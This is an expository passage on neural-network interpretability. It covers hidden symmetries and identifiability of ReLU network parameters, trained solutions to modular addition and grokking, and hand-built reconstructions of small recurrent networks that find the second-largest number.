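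Each hidden neuron removes one dimension in this way, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar proved that an architecture reaches this maximum whenever its input and all its hidden layers have width at least two. A network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output has 13 parameters (6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias), so its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. For the XOR networks with two hidden neurons, it is 9 − 2 = 7.

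Full functional dimension rules out continuous hidden symmetries, but not isolated ones. Ramakrishnan's network θ₁, which also has 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output, has the full functional dimension of 10, but a sign-flipped version of it computes the same function.

### An open set, but not all networks

Grillo and Montúfar also proved that each of these architectures has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters (unique up to order and scale). Because the set is open, it contains a small ball of parameters around each of its members, so random weights have some chance of landing in it. The theorem does not determine how large that chance is, and they list this as an open question. For one hidden layer, the corresponding result covers all parameters except a set of probability zero.

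The proof has three steps. The first builds a network, layer by layer, in which every boundary visibly crosses all the boundaries of the preceding layer. To keep the crossings visible, each layer has at least one active neuron for every input in a chosen region. These properties remain true after small changes to the weights, so they hold on an open set. The second step shows that any other network with the same architecture and function must also have these properties, unless its weights are special. The third shows that special weights can produce only a lower-dimensional set of functions, so discarding the networks that compute those functions still leaves an open set.

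Earlier theorems covered networks whose layers never get wider and networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grigsby and colleagues proved the second result, but Grillo and Montúfar found a gap in the proof. The original construction makes the boundaries cross without ensuring that a later layer is active at the crossing, so some crossings may not show up in the function. The new proof closes this gap but does not cover architectures with a one-neuron layer. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of those architectures have no identifiable parameters.

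### Neurons that are always on

One might expect hidden symmetries to come only from spare neurons, so that trimming a network would get rid of them. Grillo and Montúfar proved that this is false. Consider two neurons in a later layer,

p = σ(2a₁ + a₂ + 1) and q = σ(a₁ + 3a₂ + 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are outputs of the preceding layer. These are never negative, so p and q are always on and the ReLU has no effect on them. Suppose the network has two outputs, p + q and p − q. Now replace p with

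p′ = σ(2.5a₁ + 2.5a₂ + 1.5)

which always equals p + 0.5q. The outputs become p′ + 0.5q and p′ − 1.5q, and the function is the same as before. The neuron p gives a₁ twice the weight of a₂, whereas p′ weights them equally, so one cannot read much into either pattern. Mixing neurons usually breaks a ReLU layer, but these two behave like neurons in a linear network.

Neither neuron is removable, because the two outputs need two different combinations of a₁ and a₂. If p + q were the only output, a single neuron σ(3a₁ + 4a₂ + 2) could replace both. The theorem applies to networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer (including input and output) and at least four in the last hidden layer. Every such architecture has both an open set of identifiable parameters and an open set of parameters that have a continuous hidden symmetry but no removable neuron.

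Grillo and Montúfar count two new directions for each such pair, which come from the mixing. They seem to have missed two more, because one can also raise the bias of p or q and lower the output biases to compensate. The total of four agrees with a formula in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). The proof that no neuron is removable depends on this count, but it still works with four directions unless some hidden layer lies between two layers of two neurons each.

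### Other sources of hidden symmetry

Grigsby and colleagues describe four further mechanisms.

If a second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it stays off for every input, because the first layer's ReLU outputs are never negative. Small changes to its parameters therefore don't change the network's output.

**Two connected neurons may never be on together.** The second-layer neuron σ(−5σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − 1) is on only when x₁ is below −1, where σ(x₁) is off. The weight −5 could be −1, −100 or 0 without changing the function. Reading it as strong inhibition would be a mistake, because the inhibition never changes the neuron's output.

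**A later layer can erase earlier detail.** If its neurons are all off throughout a region of the input space, parameters that matter only there have no effect on the output.

**Inputs confined to a flat subspace.** Suppose a neuron's inputs satisfy a₁ + a₂ = 1 whenever it is on. Then adding a small t to both incoming weights and subtracting t from the bias leaves its total unchanged whenever it is on. Such a constraint can easily arise when a layer is wider than the network's input. For example, if the network has two inputs and three neurons in a layer are on, the values of those three neurons lie on a plane in three-dimensional space.

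### How often random weights have hidden symmetries

To estimate how common these symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures from a standard distribution of starting weights. They computed the functional dimension at each setting from a large sample of inputs. The table gives the share of settings with full functional dimension for networks whose input is as wide as their hidden layers.

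| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries become much more common as networks get deeper and rarer as they get wider, but the decrease with width occurs only if the input dimension grows too. When Grigsby and colleagues fixed the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full functional dimension fell slightly. They suggest that boundaries are more likely to cross in higher-dimensional input spaces, which leaves fewer weights undetermined.

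The method can underestimate the functional dimension but never overestimate it, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. It is unclear which mechanism dominates. Among the wider and shallower networks, the measured dimensions clustered at values about one layer width apart. Neither mechanism explains this spacing, because a neuron that never switches on should reduce the dimension by two widths, and a pair of neurons that are never on together should reduce it by only one dimension. These networks were all untrained, and training could make hidden symmetries more or less common.

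### Two hidden layers: boundaries that disappear

For two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues could describe the symmetries exactly, provided that the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and the weights are not special. (Their title says "three-layer" because they count the output.)

They start from which first-layer boundaries remain visible. If a second-layer neuron is on at even one point of a first-layer boundary, then every network of the same architecture that computes the same function has that boundary, special weights aside. If all second-layer neurons are off along the whole boundary, it leaves no trace in the function. For example, consider three networks:

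- P = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1)
- Q = σ(σ(x₁ + 2) − σ(x₂) − 3)
- R = σ(σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₂) − 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First layer of P | First layer of Q | First layer of R | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 5, 1 | 7, 1 | 4, 0 | 3 |
| (5, −2) | 5, 0 | 7, 0 | 7, 2 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −3) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 3 | 0 |

The three networks agree on every input. In P, the first neuron switches on at x₁ = 0, but the second layer is always off there, since its total is −1 or less. Q can therefore move this threshold and correct the second-layer bias without changing the function. In R, the first neuron compares the two inputs instead of responding to x₁ alone. Someone inspecting the first layer would describe what its first neuron detects in three different ways, and the function gives no reason to prefer one. The change from P to R is possible only because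 the second layer has a single neuron. With two or more, the threshold can still move but the direction cannot change.

These results give a simple test of identifiability. Write each second-layer neuron's incoming weights and bias as a row of numbers. The parameters fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

- Some row is entirely negative, so that its neuron never switches on.
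- Some row is entirely positive, so that its neuron is always on.
- One column of weights is entirely positive and all the other numbers are negative, as in P, whose only row is (1, −1, −1).

If each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the share of identifiable parameters, calculated from the test, is 53% when each of the two hidden layers has two neurons, 85% when each has five and 99% when each has ten. In this setting, hidden symmetries are therefore mainly a problem for very small networks.

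Gegenfurtner and colleagues also derive an algorithm that decides whether two sets of parameters compute the same function, in time polynomial in the network's size. As before, the first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, and neither network may have special weights. The second condition limits the algorithm's use for comparing a trained network with a construction, because hand-picked weights are often special. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow exponentially for wider first layers.

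With three hidden layers, checking neighboring layers is no longer enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that each adjacent pair of layers can be identifiable on its own while the whole network is not. A small example shows how this can happen:

- first layer: a₁ = σ(x₁), a₂ = σ(x₂)
- second layer: p = σ(2a₁ − a₂ + 1), q = σ(−a₁ + 2a₂ + 1)
- third layer: r = σ(p + q − 1)

The second and third layers both pass the sign test. On their own, they can receive negative inputs. At a₁ = a₂ = −5, for example, p and q are both off, so r is off too. But in the full network a₁ and a₂ are never negative. The totals inside p and q then add up to a₁ + a₂ + 2, so p + q is at least 2 and r is always on. One can therefore raise r's bias and lower the output bias to match without changing the network's function. This freedom appears only when one considers all three layers together.

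### A complete set of rewriting rules

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a list of rules for changing a network without changing its function, rather than conditions under which its weights are unique. They prove that the list is complete, meaning that if two networks compute the same function, finitely many applications of the rules turn one into the other. The networks may have different widths and depths.

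The rules come from a logic in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a version of "or"
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a version of "and"
- ¬x = 1 − x, "not"

On the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. The "and" is also a ReLU neuron, σ(x + y − 1). The two hand constructions for XOR are two familiar definitions of "exclusive or". On the unit square, construction A equals (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y), "x or y, but not both", and construction B equals (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬x), "x and not y, or y and not x". The two definitions are equivalent in ordinary logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic, because the law x ⊕ x = x no longer holds. The two formulas have different values at (0.5, 0.5).

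The proof translates each network into a formula and then uses the logician C. C. Chang's theorem that the axioms of this logic suffice to derive any formula from any other with the same truth values. Zhang and Bölcskei first treat networks with whole-number weights and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. They then add rules for rational and real weights, and extend the result to any bounded box of inputs by rescaling. The networks must meet a mild technical condition. Some intermediate steps may not correspond to networks, so a derivation is not necessarily a path from network to network.

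Completeness does not make the weights unique, and it guarantees only that a finite derivation exists, which could be very long. Several of the rules reorder or rescale neurons, or remove parts that do nothing. Others act across several layers at once. One of these is the associative law, x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z, which in terms of ReLUs becomes

1 − σ(σ(1 − y − z) − x) = 1 − σ(σ(1 − x − y) − z)

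for inputs between 0 and 1. Both sides compute min(1, x + y + z). On the left, the inner neuron measures how far y + z falls short of 1, and on the right, the inner neuron does the same for x + y. The two networks compute different intermediate quantities, although their outputs are identical.

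## Training experiments on modular addition, where a solution can be written down

The proofs show which weights compute the same function, but not which of those weights training will reach. Researchers study this by training networks on a task for which they can also write down weights by hand, then comparing the two sets of weights. They usually use modular addition because its known solutions have an easily recognized form. Networks trained on it learn weights of this form, but the details vary from run to run, and ReLU networks can learn a somewhat different shape from the one in the original formula.

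### The task

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to return a + b, minus p if the sum reaches p. With p = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. There are only p² possible pairs, so researchers can check a network on every one. They usually train on some of the pairs and test on the rest. Many networks memorize the training pairs first and get the test pairs right only much later, often suddenly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

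The network has one hidden layer and a separate input for each possible value of a and of b. The inputs for the actual values are 1 and the others are 0. Without biases, a neuron's total input is u(a) + v(b), the sum of one weight for a and one for b. The neuron applies its activation function to this total, then adds the result, multiplied by a weight w(c), to the output for each possible answer c. The network's prediction is the answer with the highest output.

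Each neuron has 3p weights, or 291 when p = 97. The input does not encode that 3 comes between 2 and 4, so any such order in the weights must come from training.

### Cosine weights that add

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a solution for a network whose activation function is the square instead of ReLU. Every weight lies on a cosine wave:

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + α)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + β)

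w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

The frequency k is the number of full waves between 0 and p. The phases α and β shift the waves sideways, and the phase of the outgoing wave has to be their sum. Each neuron has its own k, α and β.

Call the three angles r, s and t. Squaring the neuron's total gives

(cos r + cos s)² = cos² r + cos² s + 2 cos r cos s

and the last term equals cos(r + s) + cos(r − s). Squaring has thus produced a wave in a + b. Multiplying cos(r + s) by the outgoing weight cos t gives ½cos(r + s − t) + ½cos(r + s + t). In the first of these terms the phases cancel:

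r + s − t = 2πk(a + b − c)/p

For prime p, this term's cosine is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. The other terms each have a phase that depends on α or β. Gromov draws α and β at random, so these terms nearly cancel when summed over the neurons of a wide network.

What remains is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency. For p = 5 there are two distinct frequencies:

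| a + b − c (mod 5) | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |

For 3 + 4, the output for c = 2 is therefore 2 and the other four outputs are −0.5. One frequency would also put the right answer first, but with a gap of 0.69 instead of 2.5. At p = 97, a single frequency of amplitude 1 leaves a gap of only 0.002, so a little noise could put a wrong answer first.

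Random phases never cancel perfectly. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, showed that six neurons per frequency can do so exactly. In one version, the six neurons form three pairs. The two neurons of a pair differ by half a wave in β, which reverses the sign of both v and w. Together they compute

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

where x and y are the waves in a and b. The pair multiplies the two waves, and everything that depends on only one of the numbers drops out. Some unwanted terms are left, with phases that depend on α and β. Setting α = β to 0°, 120° and 240° in the three pairs removes them, because three cosines spaced a third of a cycle apart add up to zero. For p = 5 this makes twelve neurons. With the outgoing weights divided by 3, their outputs are exactly the sums in the table.

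### What counts as a match

The formula doesn't fix which frequencies the network uses, how many neurons share a frequency, or the values of α and β. When p is prime, the task itself can't favor one frequency over another either, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo p changes the frequencies of the waves but keeps the addition table correct. The network has a separate input for each number, so nothing in training favors the original labels.

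There is therefore no reason to expect a trained network to have Gromov's exact weights. It matches his solution if its weights belong to the same family, in which each neuron's weights are waves of a single frequency and the outgoing phase is the sum of the incoming phases. Two networks in this family can compute different functions. If one uses ten frequencies and the other uses all of them, they may assign the same label to every input but produce different outputs.

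Squared activations add a further freedom that ReLU networks lack. If two neurons have the same outgoing weights, only the sum of their squared totals matters, and a rotation that mixes them doesn't change this sum. For instance, (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2x² + 2y². The function therefore doesn't always determine what each neuron computes, so clean waves in individual neurons are evidence about training as well as about the function.

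### What training finds with squared activations

Gromov trained networks on about half of the pairs for p = 97, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The weights became periodic, and the outgoing phases came close to the sum of the incoming ones. AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, brought them even closer. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random phases do.

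In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network and disagreed. They write in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. They give no measurements there, so it is hard to know what did not match. The difference may be in the phases, which are random in Gromov's formula, although Gromov also observed that trained phases are not independent of each other.

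Tian's results support this reading. Tian's framework, CoGS (Composing Global Solutions), uses the fact that, with squared activations, the squared error depends on the weights only through certain sums over the neurons. In a perfect solution of the kind Tian constructs, some of these sums equal 1 and the unwanted ones equal 0. Tian combines two small groups of neurons by pairing every neuron in one with every neuron in the other and adding their phases. Each sum for the combined group is the product of the two groups' corresponding sums, so an unwanted sum is 0 if it is 0 for either group. The six-neuron solution combines a group of two with a group of three in this way.

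Two groups of two neurons can also be combined into a four-neuron group. Its output includes an extra term that depends only on c, which acts like a fixed bias on each answer. One six-neuron group with slightly adjusted outgoing weights can cancel this term for the whole network, so every other frequency needs only four neurons.

To test these predictions, Tian trained networks with 512 neurons on 90% of the pairs, for p = 23, 71 and 127, with weight decay and five seeds each. Tian then grouped the neurons by frequency and tried to factor each group. About 95% of the groups factored into the predicted two-by-two or two-by-three form, with small errors. The predicted components accounted for about 98% of the structure, and Tian attributes most of the rest to training that stopped too early. Among the groups that factored, the share with four neurons rose from 47% at p = 23 to 83% at p = 127.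 At p = 127, networks contained an average of about 1.4 of the specially adjusted six-neuron groups, while the theory requires one.

The 95% refers to groups of neurons within networks, not to whole networks, and the comparison ignores differences in scale and reflection. It is still a much stricter test than checking whether the weights look periodic, because it tests how the phases within a group relate to each other.

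CoGS also yields perfect solutions that training did not produce. Some combinations of small groups never appeared in Tian's networks, and neither did pure memorization, which uses p² neurons, each responding most strongly to one particular pair of inputs. For p = 23, memorization takes 529 neurons, too many for the networks with 512. It would have fitted into the 1,024-neuron networks that Tian also trained for p = 23, but the groups in those networks again had mostly four or six neurons.

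### Why training avoids the other solutions

Weight decay is part of the explanation. In a squared neuron, the useful part of the output is a product of three weights, one each for a, b and c. If eight neurons replace one, each must contribute an eighth of that output, so its weights are half as large and their squares a quarter as large. The sum of squared weights across the eight neurons is therefore twice the original. In general, this sum grows as the cube root of the number of neurons that replace one. At p = 23, the memorizing solution has roughly five times the sum of squares of a network made of four-neuron groups.

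Tian proved a related result. If a perfect solution is the product of a smaller perfect solution and another group of neurons, a path of zero loss connects the two solutions, and weight decay can push the network along it towards the smaller one. In the experiments, stronger weight decay shifted the groups towards fewer neurons, until all the weights collapsed to zero. But Tian has not shown that such a path leads from memorization to the cosine solutions.

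Morwani, Edelman and colleagues explain why each neuron has only one frequency in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The margin for a pair of inputs is the output for the right answer minus the highest output for any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs, which is 2.5 in the example with p = 5. Larger weights raise the margin automatically, so networks have to be compared with the overall size of the weights held fixed.

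Morwani and colleagues proved that, with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin has the cosine form. Each neuron has a single frequency, its outgoing phase is the sum of its incoming phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The reason is again a product of three factors. If a neuron splits its squared length equally between two frequencies, each factor is divided by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two products add up to only 0.71 of what a single frequency would give.

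Other solutions fit every pair without being sparse in frequency, but their margins are smaller. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on weight size goes to zero, the margin of the weights that minimize the penalized training loss approaches the largest possible margin. Gradient descent may not find these weights.

The proof also penalizes the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths, rather than the usual sum of squares. With cubes, the penalty is the same for eight half-size neurons as for one full-size neuron. So this theorem explains the pure frequencies but not the small groups, which ordinary weight decay favors.

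*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the course of training and describes a competition among the frequencies within each neuron. At the start, random weights contain a little of every frequency. The neuron's three waves at a given frequency reinforce one another, so a stronger frequency grows disproportionately faster. In a simplified example where an amplitude x grows at the rate x², an amplitude that starts at 0.02 becomes infinite at time 50, while one that starts at 0.01 has only reached 0.02 by then. Which frequency wins in each neuron depends on the initial amplitudes and on how well the phases line up, and therefore on the random seed.

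Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves matter. Weight decay acts as a threshold in their equations. In the simplified example, the growth rate becomes x² − λx, so an amplitude that starts below λ dies out. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, find that squared networks starting from very small weights learn the frequencies one after another, largest coefficients first.

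Weight decay can decide the outcome in some settings, but it cannot be the only reason why waves appear. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which 10% of the training labels were random, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Without weight decay, the networks fitted all the training labels and got 0% on the test pairs. With a little weight decay they got almost everything right, and with somewhat more they no longer fitted the wrong labels. Gromov's squared networks, however, found the periodic solution without weight decay.

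*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training does not always produce waves either. The paper studies a single ReLU neuron trained on the whole addition table without weight decay, for any prime p of at least 5. From some starting weights, the neuron switches off for every input and stays off, and its weights can then contain every frequency in equal measure. From other starting weights, it stays on for one pair of inputs and memorizes that entry. Each outcome has a positive probability when the starting weights are random. The result rules out any theory in which training alone forces every neuron into a single frequency. It doesn't contradict the experiments on wide networks, because one neuron cannot solve the task.

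### ReLU networks learn flatter waves

The theorems on margins and on CoGS cover only squared activations. Gromov found by experiment that the cosine weights also work with ReLU, given more neurons, but could not prove it. Swaroop proved it for random phases as the width goes to infinity in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), and also examined in detail what ReLU networks learn.

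Swaroop trained networks with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, using 15 seeds and strong weight decay. The networks averaged 99.98% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Most neurons had one dominant frequency, and it was always the same for u, v and w. In these neurons, the outgoing phase was almost exactly the sum of the incoming phases, with a correlation of 0.9986. Switching off all the other neurons changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

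So far this agrees with Gromov's formula, but the incoming weights were closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. With ideal square waves, each incoming weight is 1 or −1. The two weights for a and b then sum to 2, 0 or −2, and the ReLU outputs zero unless the sum is 2. The neuron is therefore on only when a is in the high half of its wave and b is in the high half of its own. When both are, a + b is probably near the sum of the two peak positions, and the outgoing weights are largest for answers there. Each neuron gives only a rough indication of the answer, but their contributions add up to the largest output for the right one.

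Swaroop calculated how strong these votes are. With square incoming waves and cosine outgoing waves, a neuron adds 0.20 to the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. With cosines throughout, it adds 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore slightly higher for the square waves (0.30) than for the cosines (0.28). With squared activations, however, cosines give better accuracy. Swaroop suggests that ReLU training moves towards square waves because they are slightly more accurate, though a small difference in accuracy doesn't prove the cause.

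"Square" is also slightly too strong a description. Swaroop measured the share of incoming weights that lie close to the wave's high or low level. The ReLU networks averaged 0.68, compared with 1 for a perfect square wave and about 0.30 for a pure cosine. A square wave also contains a component at three times the main frequency, with a third of its strength. In the trained networks this ratio rose to 0.22 as the width increased, and in a cosine it is zero. The typical wave therefore seems to have a flat top, a flat bottom and sloping sides. In the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues, about 90% of the power in a neuron's incoming weights was at one frequency, which is consistent with this shape. The figure is 100% for a cosine and 81% for a square wave.

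He et al., by contrast, report ReLU networks whose weights follow cosines almost perfectly. They trained on all pairs, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, and their network applies the same incoming weights to a and b. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference changes the shape of the weights.

Sharing the weights also forces α = β, so the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one, as He and colleagues observed, and it prevents one kind of unwanted term from canceling. With squared activations and evenly spread phases, the network's outputs then have extra peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, half as high as the main one. For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the output is 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for the answers 1 and 3, and −1 for the others. The labels are still right, but the function differs from the one in Gromov's formula.

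### Replacing the trained weights

Weights can resemble waves without the network relying on those waves to compute its answers. Swaroop therefore replaced the trained weights with ideal waves of amplitude 1 and set all biases to 0. Only four numbers per neuron were kept from training, namely its dominant frequency and the phases of its three waves. In a network with 256 neurons, this reduces about 74,500 weights to 1,024 numbers.

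The table gives the accuracy of such networks and of constructions with random phases. The column headings list the incoming wave first.

| Source of the phases | Trained network itself | Cosine, cosine | Square, cosine | Square, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 97.9% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Network after full training | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 98.4% |
| Network that has just memorized the training pairs | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 73.6% |
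| Network trained with 30% wrong labels | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 88.8% |

Ideal waves with phases taken from a fully trained network are almost as accurate as the network. They are also more accurate than waves with random phases, which confirms that training coordinates the phases across neurons. But cosines are now as accurate as square waves, although the trained weights look more like square waves, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either shape. Someone who had tested only cosines would have found a nearly perfect replacement for the trained weights and might have concluded that the network uses cosines.

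The most surprising result is in the last row. With 30% of the training labels wrong, the trained networks scored 0.40% on the test pairs, below the 1% expected from guessing, yet a network built from their phases scored 95.8%. As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights and got about 1%, so the solution does not come from the procedure. Swaroop also took the outgoing phases from the trained weights, rather than forcing them to equal the sum of the incoming phases.

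Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already encoded while memorizing. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the weights contain the frequencies and phases of a solution. Whatever else the weights contain overrides that solution, and the network as a whole gives wrong answers. Near-perfect accuracy after such a replacement therefore doesn't establish that the original network computes the same thing. One also has to compare the two networks' outputs, which hardly ever agree on the test pairs here.

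The procedure can fail, which makes its successes more informative. Tanh networks solved the task with 99.6% accuracy, but replacing their weights with square and cosine waves reduced this to 0.8%. The likely reason is a symmetry. Shifting both incoming waves by half a cycle reverses the sign of the neuron's total, and so of its tanh, but leaves a + b at the same point on its wave. Without biases, the positive and negative contributions therefore cancel on average, leaving no signal about a + b. ReLU keeps a signal because it equals ½z + ½|z|, and only the ½z term cancels. The trained tanh networks must use something that the replacement omits, perhaps their biases or the vertical offsets of their waves.

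### How the task helps

In these experiments, researchers know a family of solutions in advance, can measure how closely the trained weights fit it, and can test every possible input after replacing those weights. The fit is very unlikely to be an accident. On Swaroop's measure of how strongly one frequency dominates a neuron's weights, most trained neurons score above 7.5, while random weights typically score 2 to 3.

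But modular addition is an unusually favorable case. Shifting all the numbers around the clock leaves its table looking the same, and waves are the natural way to describe anything with this symmetry, so researchers knew to look for them. The same patterns can appear inside a larger task. In *Assign and Add* (2026), which studies networks trained on compositional arithmetic, the totals of one neuron match Gromov's prediction for frequency 11 almost perfectly. But that task includes modular addition as a component, and the comparison shows only one neuron.

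A trained network that fits one family of constructions well may also fit another. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a different ReLU construction, whose incoming weights resemble "Pizza", another algorithm that researchers have found in trained networks. Researchers have also proposed rival explanations of the same networks trained on operations in more general mathematical groups.

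Gromov's networks learned multiplication modulo p, but Gromov had no formula for their weights. A solution with waves exists for the nonzero numbers, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With p = 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so these numbers have the logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying 4 by 3 then means adding their logarithms, 2 and 3, and subtracting 4 to get 1, which is the logarithm of the answer, 2. A network could do this addition with the same cosine weights as before. But someone who didn't know to order the weights by logarithm, and plotted them in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, would see the wave out of sequence, and with a large p it would look like noise.

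## Rebuilding small trained networks by hand: finding the second-largest number

With modular addition, researchers had a formula before they looked at the trained weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, started with the weights. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) introduces a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers studied three of them closely, and each analysis helped them write a more accurate network by hand, but they think they more or less fully understand only the two smaller ones.

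### Recurrent networks

All three networks are recurrent, which means that they take in a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden neurons start at zero. When the number xₜ arrives, their new values are

hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + uxₜ)

Here u holds one weight per neuron for the incoming number, and W holds the weights from each hidden neuron to every hidden neuron, including itself. After the last number, a matrix V turns the hidden values into one output for each position in the sequence. Written out step by step, the network is a deep ReLU network with one hidden layer per number, except that the layers share their weights and each receives a new input.

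The task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 8, 5, 1, the answer is the third position. The network's answer is the position with the highest output. ARC measures accuracy on sequences drawn from the standard normal distribution. The examples below use whole numbers, which is harmless because the networks have no biases, so multiplying a sequence by a positive number never changes their answer.

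With d hidden neurons and n numbers, u has d weights, W has d² and V has nd. The table shows the three networks and the ones ARC built by hand.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

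### Two numbers: the signs match and the values do not

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. To read the trained weights, ARC first fixes the scale of each neuron, as in the canonical form for one hidden layer. As before, rescaling a neuron by a factor k multiplies its incoming weights by k and divides its outgoing weights by k, but the outgoing weights now include those that lead back into the hidden layer. The neuron's weight to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays the same.

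Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 0.5 and a weight of −0.9 to itself, receives the other neuron's value with weight 0.6, and passes its own value on with weight 2.4. Rescaling the neuron with k = 2 changes these weights to 1, −0.9, 1.2 and 1.2. ARC chooses k for each neuron so that its input weight becomes 1 or −1. This fixes each neuron's scale, and the remaining weights fall into clear ranges.

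| Weight | Trained network | Hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first neuron, input to second neuron | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Each neuron to itself | from −1 up to, but not including, 0 | −1 |
| Each neuron to the other | 1 or more | 1 |
| First neuron to first output, second neuron to second output | positive | 1 |
| First neuron to second output, second neuron to first output | negative | −1 |

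The hand-built network has the simplest whole number from each range:

u = (1, −1)

W = rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)

V = rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

After the first number, the network's hidden values are σ(x₁) and σ(−x₁). One of them is always zero, and the first minus the second is x₁, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. After the second number, the hidden values are therefore σ(x₂ − x₁) and σ(x₁ − x₂), the same two neurons as in construction B for XOR. This network subtracts them instead of adding them, which gives the outputs x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The first output is higher exactly when x₁ is the smaller number.

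| Sequence | Hidden values after the first number | Hidden values after the second number | Outputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | first position |
| (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | second position |

The trained network makes about one mistake in 13,000 pairs. To see where they come from, call the first neuron's weight to itself −a and its weight to the other neuron c. When x₁ is positive, the hidden values after the second number are

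σ(x₂ − ax₁) and σ(cx₁ − x₂)

In the hand-built network a and c are both 1, and one neuron switches off exactly where the other switches on. If a is below 1 and c above 1, there is a band, with x₂ between ax₁ and cx₁, where both are on. (The other way round, there would be a band where both are off and the network outputs two zeros.) Outside the band the answer is always right. Inside it, if the output weights are all 1 or −1, the answer changes at

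x₂ = x₁(a + c)/2

This boundary is correct whenever a + c = 2. A network with a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, and the same two values for the second neuron, therefore also reaches exactly 100% accuracy, although it computes a different function, with outputs of 3.5 and −3.5 on (3, 5). Changing both 1.5s to 1.501 moves the boundary to x₂ = 1.0005x₁, and the network then gives the wrong answer for pairs such as (1, 1.0003).

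According to ARC, the trained network has an imbalance of about this size. In both bands (the second is for negative x₁), the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Random pairs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the two wedges of wrong answers contain about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all pairs, or roughly 1 in 13,000.

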